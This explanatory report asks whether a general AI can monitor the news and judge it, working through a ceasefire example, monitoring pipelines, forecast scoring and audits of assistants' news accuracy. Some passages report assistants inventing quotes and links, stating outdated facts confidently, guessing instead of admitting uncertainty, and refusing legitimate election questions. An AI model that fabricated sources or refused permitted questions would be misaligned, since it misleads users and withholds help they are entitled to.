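# Does a general AI that can monitor the news and make reasoned judgements exist?

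## What would a general AI that monitors the news and judges it have to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts that the term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed too far. They were bothered by projects like Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. Researchers still don't agree on a definition of AGI. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), said he believed AGI had arrived but left users to decide whether his company's new model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

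A general AI system should be able to do many jobs, including following the news and judging it. An analyst on a foreign desk who does this job reads incoming reports, picks out those that matter, decides whether to believe them, works out what they make likely, and changes her mind when later reports contradict them. A general AI system that did her job would have to meet four conditions: generality, monitoring, reasoned judgement and autonomy.

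A general system can handle many kinds of task. News work requires a fair amount of this range, since judging a single peace agreement can take knowledge of international law, geography and party politics. But a system could do all of that very well and still be bad at planning a laboratory experiment or learning an unfamiliar game, so tests of generality have to include tasks beyond the news.

Monitoring means detecting relevant events without being pointed to them. Someone still has to tell the AI what to watch, such as a particular war, but the AI then has to detect events in that war itself. When someone asks a chatbot "Did they sign the ceasefire?", the person has already done the monitoring, because she suspected that something had happened and went to check.

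A reasoned judgement follows from the evidence and comes from a system with a good record of accuracy. A system can meet one condition without the other. If it predicts that every ceasefire will fail, it will be right throughout a run of failures without having weighed any evidence. It can also reason flawlessly from a false report and reach a wrong conclusion.

Autonomy means that no person is involved between the instruction and the result. If an editor checks every alert before it goes out, the editor and the machine may work very well together, but the results are due to both of them.

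### A ceasefire, step by step

Suppose an editor asks a system to report when the two governments in a named war agree to a ceasefire, and then to keep estimating the chance that it lasts three months. This request involves at least five tasks.

The system would first have to detect the event, which is harder than searching for a word. Most articles that contain "ceasefire" are about proposals, demands and refusals, while the article that matters may use "truce" or "cessation of hostilities" instead, and may be in a language the editor doesn't read. The system would also need a very low error rate. If it checks the news every hour and wrongly concludes in one check out of a thousand that the governments have agreed, it will raise about nine false alarms in a year's 8,760 checks, while the war may produce one real ceasefire or none.

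The system would therefore have to verify reports before sending an alert. A mediator's announcement is weaker evidence than a statement from each government, and ten outlets repeating one agency report count as one source. Waiting for better confirmation reduces false alarms but delays the alert, so either the system or the editor's instruction would have to set how much delay is acceptable for an extra confirmation.

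Judging means estimating the probability that the ceasefire will survive. The AI could reasonably start with how often comparable ceasefires have lasted that long, then adjust for whether anyone monitors the front line in this one, whether armed groups outside the agreement can wreck it, and what each government would gain by fighting again.

After that, the system has to keep updating its estimate. A report of shelling should lower it, by an amount that depends on how much more common such reports are before collapses than during ceasefires that hold. The estimate should also change when nothing happens, which is easier to overlook. If the ceasefire starts with a 40% chance of lasting ninety days and the daily risk of collapse is constant, then after sixty quiet days its chance of lasting the remaining thirty is 0.4 raised to the power of one third, or about 74%. A system that recalculates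 only when an article arrives would still give 40%.

The last task, reporting, also involves judgement. The editor wants to hear about a fall from 60% to 25%, but probably not one from 61% to 60%. She also needs the report to separate what the governments have confirmed from what the system has inferred.

A mistake at any stage tends to damage the stages after it. If each of the five stages is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is correct about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). Independence is a crude assumption, because a good verification step catches errors in detection, and a system that misreads the agreement will probably make related mistakes at every later stage.

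### Why a model alone has no news

The general-purpose AI systems of 2026 are built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that a developer trains to continue text. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. Training adjusts the numbers until the continuations resemble a very large body of existing text, and further training makes them useful answers. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes the company's Claude models as a family of large language models, and the current ones accept images as well as text.

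When training ends, the developer freezes the model's parameters and releases it. The model contains nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. OpenAI's specification, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. Anthropic gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, and its model comparison lists the same month for the successor, Fable 5.2. A ceasefire signed in September 2026 would be missing from all three models.

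A language model's answer wouldn't necessarily show that the model lacks recent news. The model produces a continuation whatever the question, and if its training text describes an ongoing war, it is likely to answer fluently as though the war were still going on. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for users, warns that on events after the cutoff "the model may not have accurate information". An editor waiting for news of a ceasefire would be worse off with a confident description of the front line as it stood in spring than with no answer.

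A model can get recent news through retrieval, in which software finds documents and adds them to the text that the model reads before it answers. Typically, the model writes a search request in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model may then answer or request another search. The model's numbers stay frozen throughout, so the news is only in that text and is missing from the next conversation unless something saves it.

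An agent is a model that runs in a loop like this, choosing actions such as searching or writing files and seeing their results. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. The harness supplies much of what the ceasefire job requires. A language model doesn't compute anything between calls, so a timer has to start each hourly check. A file has to store yesterday's estimate and the reasons for it, or each check starts without them. Access to the news also depends on a setting. According to Anthropic's documentation, an administrator can disable web search. The model then has only what it learned before June.

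A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that on a coding test named SWE-sweep, the Neon model scored 12.8% in a harness called mini-SWE and 39.0% in Antigravity, Google's own. Google has an interest in showing off Antigravity, and coding isn't news analysis. Still, a threefold difference with the same model is large enough that a score means rather little unless the harness is reported too.

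### How to score a judgement

People can disagree about whether a ceasefire has "lasted" if, for example, someone fires a mortar on day twelve. Forecasters therefore write down in advance what will count, because otherwise a system or a pundit can always claim afterwards to have been right in some sense. The editor might specify that the ceasefire begins when both governments confirm it publicly, and that it has failed if, within ninety days, either government declares it over or a named monitoring body reports that large-scale fighting has resumed. Settling the question by those criteria once the outcome is known is called resolution.

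The usual measure of forecasts, once the questions have resolved, is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% that a ceasefire will last scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it lasts and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it collapses. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster with an average above 0.25 has done worse than someone who always answers 50%.

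Because the error is squared, exaggerating gives a forecaster a worse score on average. If the real chance of an event is p and she states q, her average score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term reflects how uncertain the event is, and she can't control it. The first is zero only when q equals p, so if her belief is correct, she does best by stating exactly what she believes. For an event with a 60% chance, stating 60% gives an average of 0.24, while stating 90% to sound decisive gives 0.33.

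A related idea is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is desirable, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. Suppose forty of a hundred ceasefires last. A forecaster who gives each of them a 40% chance of lasting is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24, but she hasn't told the editor which ceasefires are more likely to fail. Another forecaster gives fifty of them a 70% chance, and thirty-five of those last. He gives the other fifty a 10% chance, and five of those last. He is just as well calibrated, but he has a better Brier score of 0.15 because he has distinguished the ceasefires likely to last from those likely to fail.

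The outcome of one war can't show whether a system's judgement is good or bad, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% will get the 0.64 penalty one time in five. Testing the judgement in the ceasefire job would take at least dozens of such questions, preferably about events that don't all depend on the same development.

Researchers can score the running estimate every day and average the results, but the last days are easy to forecast, because a ceasefire that has held for eighty-eight days will very probably hold for two more. An impressive average may be high largely because of those days. The fair comparison is with someone else who forecast the same event on the same dates, which is why researchers compare AI forecasts with human ones. A Brier score measures only how often and how confidently a system was right, so somebody has to look at the evidence to find out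 whether the system's conclusions followed from it.

### One system or several

The leading general-purpose systems in December 2026 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The newest is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date), with GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 as the company's most capable generally available model for technical fields, and recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses. A related model, Mythos 5.2, is available only to verified organisations, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Google's most powerful model is Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists beside the faster Neon and Hydrogen. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the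 weekly AI newsletter thezvi, calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but thinks it got worse in several practical respects, and he still mostly uses Opus 5.5.

A single system has to meet all four conditions, so finding a different product for each is not enough. A news alert service can monitor without judging anything. A forecasting program can give good probabilities for questions that people write for it without ever noticing an event on its own. An agent can work alone for days on software. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 did this in the company's own testing, coordinating hundreds of subagents (agents to which it hands parts of the work). Together these examples cover every condition except generality, but they still don't give the editor a system that watches her war.

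An engineer could perhaps connect these separate programs, and the result doesn't have to be a single neural network. A model with its harness, search tool and timer can fairly count as one system. But a good deal can go wrong where the programs connect. The alert service may pass along a rumour that the forecasting program treats as established, and neither was ever tested on the other's mistakes. The tests therefore have to be run on the whole assembled system.

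A product with a single name may use several models. Fable 5.2 has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic says that an Opus model will answer many queries on those topics instead. An editor who used Fable 5.2 to monitor both a ceasefire and a disease outbreak might therefore receive judgements from two different models. The product could still qualify, provided the tests cover the judgements she would receive, but a high score for Fable on one kind of question can't be assumed to apply to the other.

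## How does an AI system follow the news?

A system that follows the news repeats the same routine. A trigger starts each run, software collects the articles that have appeared since the previous run, and a series of filters removes some or all of them. If any remain, the system sends an alert. Only some of these steps need a language model. The model is usually the most expensive part, so developers use cheaper software to discard most of the articles before the model reads any.

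### From trigger to alert

A run can start on a schedule or in response to an event, such as an incoming email. A simple timer can handle the schedule better than a language model. Microsoft's *Tell me when*, a research post from October 2025, explains that agents can read emails and prices but fail when asked to watch for a colleague's reply or a price drop over several days, because they time their checks badly. Microsoft later released SentinelBench, a set of 100 tasks that involve waiting, and described agents that either refresh a page constantly or stop after a few attempts. A timer in the harness removes this problem but adds some delay. On average, an hourly check finds a new article half an hour after publication, and a daily check finds it after twelve hours.

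Next, software collects the articles. It may read the feeds in which websites list their newest pages, query a search service, or draw on an archive such as Media Cloud, an open collection that *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) puts at more than 1.8 billion stories. None of this requires a language model, but later steps can't recover an article the software missed. Search services' date filters can also be unreliable. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) found problems with the filters of services like Brave's, so they used a stored archive for *FutureSim*, a test in which agents forecast events as the archive replays the news day by day. If a filter lets an old article through as new, the editor waiting for a ceasefire might get an alert about last year's.

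Ordinary software can also remove duplicates. Many newspapers print news agency reports almost word for word, so a program can split each article into short overlapping runs of words and count how many runs two articles share. If they share nearly all of them, the program keeps one copy.

The system then matches the remaining articles to the user's interest, usually in two steps. A keyword search quickly removes unrelated articles, but a search for "ceasefire" misses an article that says "truce", so a second step compares meanings. An embedding model, typically much smaller than the models that write answers, turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then treats two lists, a and b, as vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near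 0 when they are unrelated. *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (2026) collected articles about known events and dropped every article that scored below 0.6 against a summary of its event.

Similarity of this kind is a crude test. "The government accepted the ceasefire" and "The government rejected the ceasefire" share a topic and most of their words, so their scores against the editor's request will probably be close. Telling them apart requires understanding the sentence, which is hard to do without a language model. The model reads each remaining article and fills in a form with who agreed to what, when, according to whom, and whether the other side has confirmed it.

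Grouping brings together the reports of one event. Software can make a first grouping by joining articles with similar embeddings and nearby dates. It will struggle when one war produces a local truce and a national ceasefire in the same week, and a language model may have to decide whether two articles describe the same event. *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* introduces StreamBench, a test for this situation that mixes articles about several simultaneous events into one stream and varies the number of articles per event from one to ten.

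The system then compares each group with its stored notes to see whether the event is new or just newly reported. The notes can be stored in a file, but comparing them generally requires a model, because "talks resume in Geneva" may describe a new round or the one already in the notes. Keeping the notes accurate for months is harder, and a later section covers that problem.

The last step is deciding whether to send an alert. If the form is well designed, one line of ordinary code can send it when both governments have confirmed. For a vaguer request, like "tell me if anything important happens", the language model has to decide.

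Developers can also save money by asking the model several questions in one call. For example, a system that asks seven questions about each article, each in a separate call, could combine them into two calls. At 2,000 articles a day, that saves 10,000 calls daily. However, the model may make more mistakes when it has to answer several questions at once, so developers should measure the error rate before and after merging calls.

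### A week of monitoring for one reporter

*LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of much of this loop on a real beat, the use of generative AI in newsrooms. Once a day, software took new links from Google Alerts, fetched the text of each page, and sent it to an OpenAI model with a prompt describing what makes a story newsworthy. The model listed each use of AI it found and rated its newsworthiness from 1 to 5. The results went into a spreadsheet.

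Before the field test, three of the researchers read twenty articles and marked 75 uses of AI that a good system should find. OpenAI's o3 found 72 of them and added 7 false ones. GPT-5, a newer model, found only 60 and added 24 false ones. Both models are now old, but the result is a good reason to test a new model on the actual task and prompt before replacing the old one.

In a week-long field test, the system processed 89 articles and extracted 274 items, and a reporter on the team rated a random 20 of them. The reporter also rated highly half of the items that the model rated 4 or higher (a precision of 0.50), and the model gave such ratings to half of the items that the reporter valued (a recall of 0.50). With only 20 items, both figures could easily have been quite different. The recall figure also overstates how much relevant news the system caught, because a story that Google Alerts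 never delivered couldn't appear among the 20.

Four of the sampled items were duplicates, because the model judged each article separately and the system had no grouping step. The model also made errors of judgement. It gave high ratings to vague ideas like "AI-driven investigative tools", which the reporter wouldn't have pursued without concrete details, and undervalued practical impact.

It's unclear how well any system could have done, because the human annotators barely agreed with each other about newsworthiness. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ceasefire job is easier in this respect because the editor can write down in advance what counts. The system was still of some use, since three of the sampled items were both highly rated and new to the reporter. A run took about twelve minutes and cost about 15 cents.

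### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Precision gets much worse when relevant articles are rare. The archive that Goel and colleagues used gained 244,000 articles from 141 news sources over 88 days, or about 2,773 a day. Suppose five of a day's articles are relevant to the editor's request, and a filter catches 90% of relevant articles and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On an average day it will flag 4.5 relevant articles and about 28 irrelevant ones, so only about 14% of its alerts will be right, even though it classifies almost 99% of all articles correctly.

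Catching more of the relevant articles hardly helps. A filter that caught all five would still be right in only 15% of its alerts, because it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 2,768 articles. To make half the alerts right, the developer would have to reduce that 1% to about 0.16%. Five relevant articles a day is also a high estimate for a ceasefire. On most days of a war there is no agreement to report, so every alert on those days is false.

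A second check makes the alerts much more accurate. Suppose a stronger model rereads the 32 or so flagged articles, keeps 90% of the relevant ones and rejects 90% of the rest. About 4 true and 3 false alerts remain, so 59% are right. The second model reads very few articles, so it can be an expensive one. However, the two filters together catch 81% of relevant articles, down from 90% with the first alone. The calculation also assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both models misclassify the same ambiguous headlines, the second check helps little.

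Grouping articles by event helps less directly, by allowing rules such as requiring at least two flagged articles about the same event before sending an alert. False flags scattered over unrelated events will rarely satisfy that rule. If all five relevant articles report one ceasefire and the filter flags each independently with a 90% chance, it will flag at least two of them more than 99.9% of the time. Grouping alone would turn the four or five alerts about the ceasefire into one, which spares the editor some reading but doesn't remove any false alerts, so the share of correct alerts could even fall.

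The rule wrongly holds back a scoop until other newspapers report it, and it lets through a false rumour that twenty newspapers repeat in their own words. An editor could set a looser rule for sources she trusts, but then she has to know which sources to trust on this particular war.

### Monitors built for one subject

The World Health Organization and its partners run Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which scans public sources for signs of outbreaks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre poster *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS)* (2022) reports that EIOS takes in 80,000 articles a day from more than 13,000 sources, and took in up to 200,000 a day during the worst of the pandemic. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of 80,000 articles, analysts would have 800 false alarms to read every day.

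EIOS relies on people to deal with this. Software sorts the articles by disease, place and similar categories, and analysts decide which deserve attention. More recently, WHO's regional office for Africa added a text classifier that separates possible health alerts from irrelevant articles. According to the EIOS newsletter, the classifier highlights promising articles in the analysts' portal, so a person still reviews them. More than 110 member states use the system, as EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security* reported when version 2.0 came out in October 2025.

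Conflict researchers use similar tools, such as GDELT, a very large database of world news that sorts reports into fixed categories of event, such as protests, threats and attacks. These categories make it easy to count attacks per month, but they can't express a request like "tell me when both governments have confirmed, and ignore local truces". A system with a language model can take that request in a sentence and follow a different subject the next day. But specialists have spent years choosing the sources and categories of a monitor like EIOS, and a general assistant given a one-sentence request doesn't have the benefit of that work.

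### Scheduled tasks in consumer assistants

The main consumer assistants now include some form of this loop. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes monitoring tasks that check for changes and notify the user when something relevant happens. These tasks can use information from earlier runs and stop once a defined condition is met. The editor could set up a task quite close to the first part of the ceasefire job in one message.

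A paid ChatGPT account can run a task at most once an hour, and a free one once a day. Free users can have three active tasks, and the most generous plans allow fifteen. Events can also start a task, but only events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, so the publication of an article can't start one directly. The editor could subscribe to a news agency's email alerts and have each email start the task, but then the agency would detect the news and ChatGPT would only check its work.

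Each hourly check can use up some of the subscriber's allowance even when it reports nothing, and thirty days without a ceasefire would take 720 checks. OpenAI warns that inactive tasks may pause automatically, and that a task pauses if an action needs the user's approval. After three weeks without a message, the editor can't tell from the silence alone whether the war is continuing or the task has stopped. A weekly message confirming that the checks are still running would easily solve this.

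Users of Gemini Spark, Google's agent for background tasks, can create topic monitors for news, finance, sports and local events. As of July 2026, Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* gives a limit of 50 active schedules and says that monitors are "not ideal for tracking fast-moving data". Run times are approximate, and Spark skips a run if the user has reached a usage limit or already has 15 tasks running.

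The other product is a set of "information agents" in Google Search. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) describes them as monitoring blogs, news sites and social posts around the clock for changes related to the user's question, and sending a written update. 9to5Google (2026) reported on 12 June that they were reaching subscribers to AI Ultra, a paid plan. In one of Google's examples, an agent tells a user about new apartment listings that fit her requirements. Detecting a ceasefire is harder than detecting a new listing, because governments announce, deny and reinterpret agreements.

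Anthropic offers something closer to a regular briefing. Its *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* says a paying user can describe a task once and have Claude deliver a report or summary on a schedule. This would suit an editor who wants a page about the war every morning.

The help pages for ChatGPT's tasks and for Gemini Spark describe limits in detail but give no rate of missed events or false alerts. An editor who wanted those numbers would have to compare a month of alerts with her own reading of the news. She would also have to check separately whether the alerts describe the events correctly.

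### A trading agent and a forecasting agent

People who need more than an hourly check can build their own system, which has become much easier. In *Can AI Reason About Politics?*, a political scientist describes an agent he built over the holidays at the end of 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Code writing most of the program. The agent looks for bets on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A contract's price is roughly the market's estimate of the event's probability, so a price of 20 cents on the dollar means about 20%.

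The agent downloads all the political contracts, and a small model, Haiku, reads each one and its resolution rules. The program then searches GDELT, which covers tens of thousands of websites in more than a hundred languages, for relevant news. Larger models, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, read the articles and estimate a probability. A dashboard lists the contracts where this estimate differs most from the market price.

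Running all 675 active contracts through Opus twice a day could have cost thousands of dollars a month. Haiku would have cost perhaps hundreds but made many more blunders. So Haiku picks out promising contracts, Sonnet takes a second look, and Opus analyses only the top 25. This is the same arrangement of cheap and expensive filters as in the false-alert calculation, and it has the same weakness, since Opus never sees a contract that Haiku wrongly discards.

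The agent's worst errors were about time. It put the chance of the Republicans winning both houses of Congress in 2026 at 52.9%, against a market price of 20%, reasoning that the elections had already taken place and the Republicans had won. This was false, and if it had been true, the estimate should have been close to 100%. Late in December 2025, the agent also considered it nearly impossible for Apple's chief executive to step down "before 2027", because it believed only a few days remained. Stating the current date in the prompt fixed most of these errors. The essay also repeats a report from X that someone else's trading bot lost $100,000 when it correctly detected Donald Trump saying "fake news" but bought the contract for the wrong week.

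The agent made other errors because it treated each contract separately. In a two-candidate race, it could give one candidate 40% and the other 70%. It also gave Britain's Labour Party a 4.1% chance of winning the next general election, when the market gave it about 25%. The author suspects that Sonnet, which handled this contract, did not account for how the British voting system favours the two large parties.

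He made money on the one completed trade he describes. Several models agreed that the Trump administration was unlikely to release more documents about Jeffrey Epstein by 28 December, so he bet against a release at 50 cents and sold above 80. He says that one trade proves nothing, and he discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, an investment firm. He thinks the agent's real strength is that it can give roughly ordinary human attention to far more contracts than a person could. But Kalshi supplies the list of events to watch and he chooses the bets, so the agent monitors the news within limits that people set.

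Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, has an agent that can monitor more obscure sources. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026) reports that the agent read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board for a question in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. For another question, it watched Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Few human forecasters can read Amharic or would want to check Vatican newsletters for weeks. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week.

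He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the company's success, and he presumably picked examples that went well. He doesn't say how often the agent missed documents it should have found. He mentions that AI forecasting agents can't always read web pages that people can, especially pages that rely on JavaScript, the code that many sites use to display their content. If an election board moved its results from a PDF to an interactive page, for example, an agent might conclude that no results had come out.

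## How accurately do AI systems report the news?

An AI system's alert about a ceasefire can arrive within the hour but misstate the terms or name the wrong signatories. Most evidence about such mistakes comes from audits in which journalists or fact-checkers ask consumer assistants about the news and grade the answers. Answering questions differs somewhat from writing alerts, but both require the assistant to find articles, read them and describe an event correctly.

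The most detailed audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search tool. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

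The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Sources were the most common problem. In 31% of answers, the links were missing, didn't support the claims, or had some other serious fault. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, missing context in 14%, and confusion of opinion with fact in 6%. The table gives the share of each assistant's answers with significant issues, calculated partly from the study's raw counts. The facts column excludes misquotations, which the journalists graded separately.

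| Assistant | Any issue | Sources | Facts | Context | Opinion as fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% | 6% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. Gemini's rate was 76% because it often gave no links, or credited a broadcaster without linking to it. This made its answers harder to check, but they had slightly fewer factual errors than any other assistant's.

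The BBC ran a smaller round in December 2024, when 45 of its journalists graded answers to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the BBC's part of the 2025 study. Some of the improvement may come from easier questions, since the larger group in 2025 had to choose them further in advance and so included fewer developing stories. But the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in 2024 and only free versions in 2025, which should have made the 2025 results worse.

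The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, and reported that 10% of respondents in a Reuters Institute survey now used chatbots for news. A Polish readership research organisation repeated the EBU study in Polish, and Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, describes the results as similar.

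### Tests from 2026

The best evidence on more recent models comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, its staff asked five leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results. The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions.

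Their most common weaknesses included old facts and missing caveats. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, an old rate that changed in June 2025. Several models also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied across the whole country.

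Some answers changed from day to day when the facts hadn't. Several models, asked when England last won a major football trophy, gave the correct answer of 2025 on some days, counting the women's European Championship, and 2022 on others. A person who asks once has a fair chance of getting the right answer. The inconsistency is worse for a system that compares each day's answer with the previous one, because a single wrong answer in a run of right ones looks like two pieces of news, a change and then a change back.

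Tests with different questions give much higher error rates. Researchers at Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% of them failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 36% figure is easier to interpret because bias is partly a matter of opinion.

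Links were the weakest point in a test by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal. Every day for a month, apparently September 2025, he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec, with a link to an article about each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 links they gave him led to an actual article. Of those articles, 142 fully matched the chatbot's summary, or about one in six of all the links. Roy's request was closer to monitoring than most audit questions are, because the chatbots had to identify the day's events themselves.

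None of these tests covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon. Full Fact's ten-week test ended in late September, before any of the three came out. The newer models may well do better, but nobody can tell how much better from their scores in mathematics or coding.

### How the errors arise

When the retrieved articles lack a detail, a language model may make up a plausible one. Direct quotations are especially prone to error because they must match the source word for word, and a paraphrase in quotation marks reads just as well. In the EBU and BBC study, 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes had significant errors in those quotes. In a BBC article about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, a union leader said her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity cited that article but gave the quote as "drastic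 pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". It also attributed a quote to the city council that the BBC's journalists couldn't find anywhere.

Full Fact traced another error after asking Gemini how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini found a running total of 14,526 arrivals up to and including 1 August, subtracted the July figure of 2,316, and reported 12,210. TRT Haber explains that the subtraction was correct, but Gemini had not removed the arrivals on 1 August. Both inputs were right and the result was plausible, so a reader would have had to redo the calculation to notice the error. Gemini could have avoided it by looking for an official half-year figure.

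An AI system may give outdated facts because the model answers from its training without searching, or because the search returns an old article. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Sometimes the model reads the current facts but fails to use them. A few weeks after Pope Francis died in April 2025, Copilot said that he was the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply.

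Developing stories are harder still, because each article may have been correct on the day it appeared. In the EBU and BBC study, 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, not counting problems with sources. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. Stating the current date in the prompt fixed most of the trading agent's errors about time, but it can't help much if the articles reach the model without dates.

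Wrong links also come partly from generation, because a model can write a convincing web address for an article that never existed. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all made up links to articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, which worried that readers would think it had deleted its coverage. Developers can prevent most such errors with software that copies addresses from the search results and tests whether each page loads. A program can't so easily tell whether the page supports the claim. Yle's journalists used the term "ceremonial citations" for real links that looked like evidence but didn't support the sentence beside them.

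A summary presents an opinion as fact when it leaves out who holds it. In an interview with Czech Radio, the politician Alexandr Vondra praised NATO's security guarantees, and Copilot repeated the praise as fact. A model can also misidentify the kind of text it is reading. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a lewd joke from a satirical Radio France programme as though it were reporting.

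Perplexity made a different mistake when it found nothing about Musk's gesture on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made it. The same inference would be dangerous in the ceasefire job. A government's news agency might not mention an agreement for a day while the government decides how to present it, and a system that reasoned like Perplexity would report that silence as a denial.

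AI assistants used to refuse questions more often. In the two weeks before the British election of July 2024, Gemini often declined to answer questions about it, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. By mid-2025, the four assistants in the EBU and BBC study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. In the toolkit they published with the study, the EBU and BBC count refusing a legitimate news question as an error. But an editor is more likely to notice a refusal than an invented answer. OpenAI researchers cited in the study argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty.

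### False stories written for machines to find

The articles discussed so far have mostly been honest. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests how chatbots handle false claims. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) reports that researchers choose ten false claims spreading online and ask each chatbot about every claim in three ways. One prompt is neutral, another assumes the claim is true, and the third tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

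NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If every remaining response was a correct rebuttal, the share of rebuttals also rose, from 51% to 65%. When prompts that the chatbots declined are excluded, the share of answers that repeated a false claim still rose, from about 26% to 35%.

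Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to fewer refusals and to web access, which lets chatbots find recent falsehoods as well as recent facts. NewsGuard (2025) described the problem in its June audit. In the first hours of a breaking story, false claims spread widely before reporters have checked them, so a search may return little else. An editor waiting for news of a ceasefire would be most exposed to false reports in those hours, which is also when an alert would be most useful to her.

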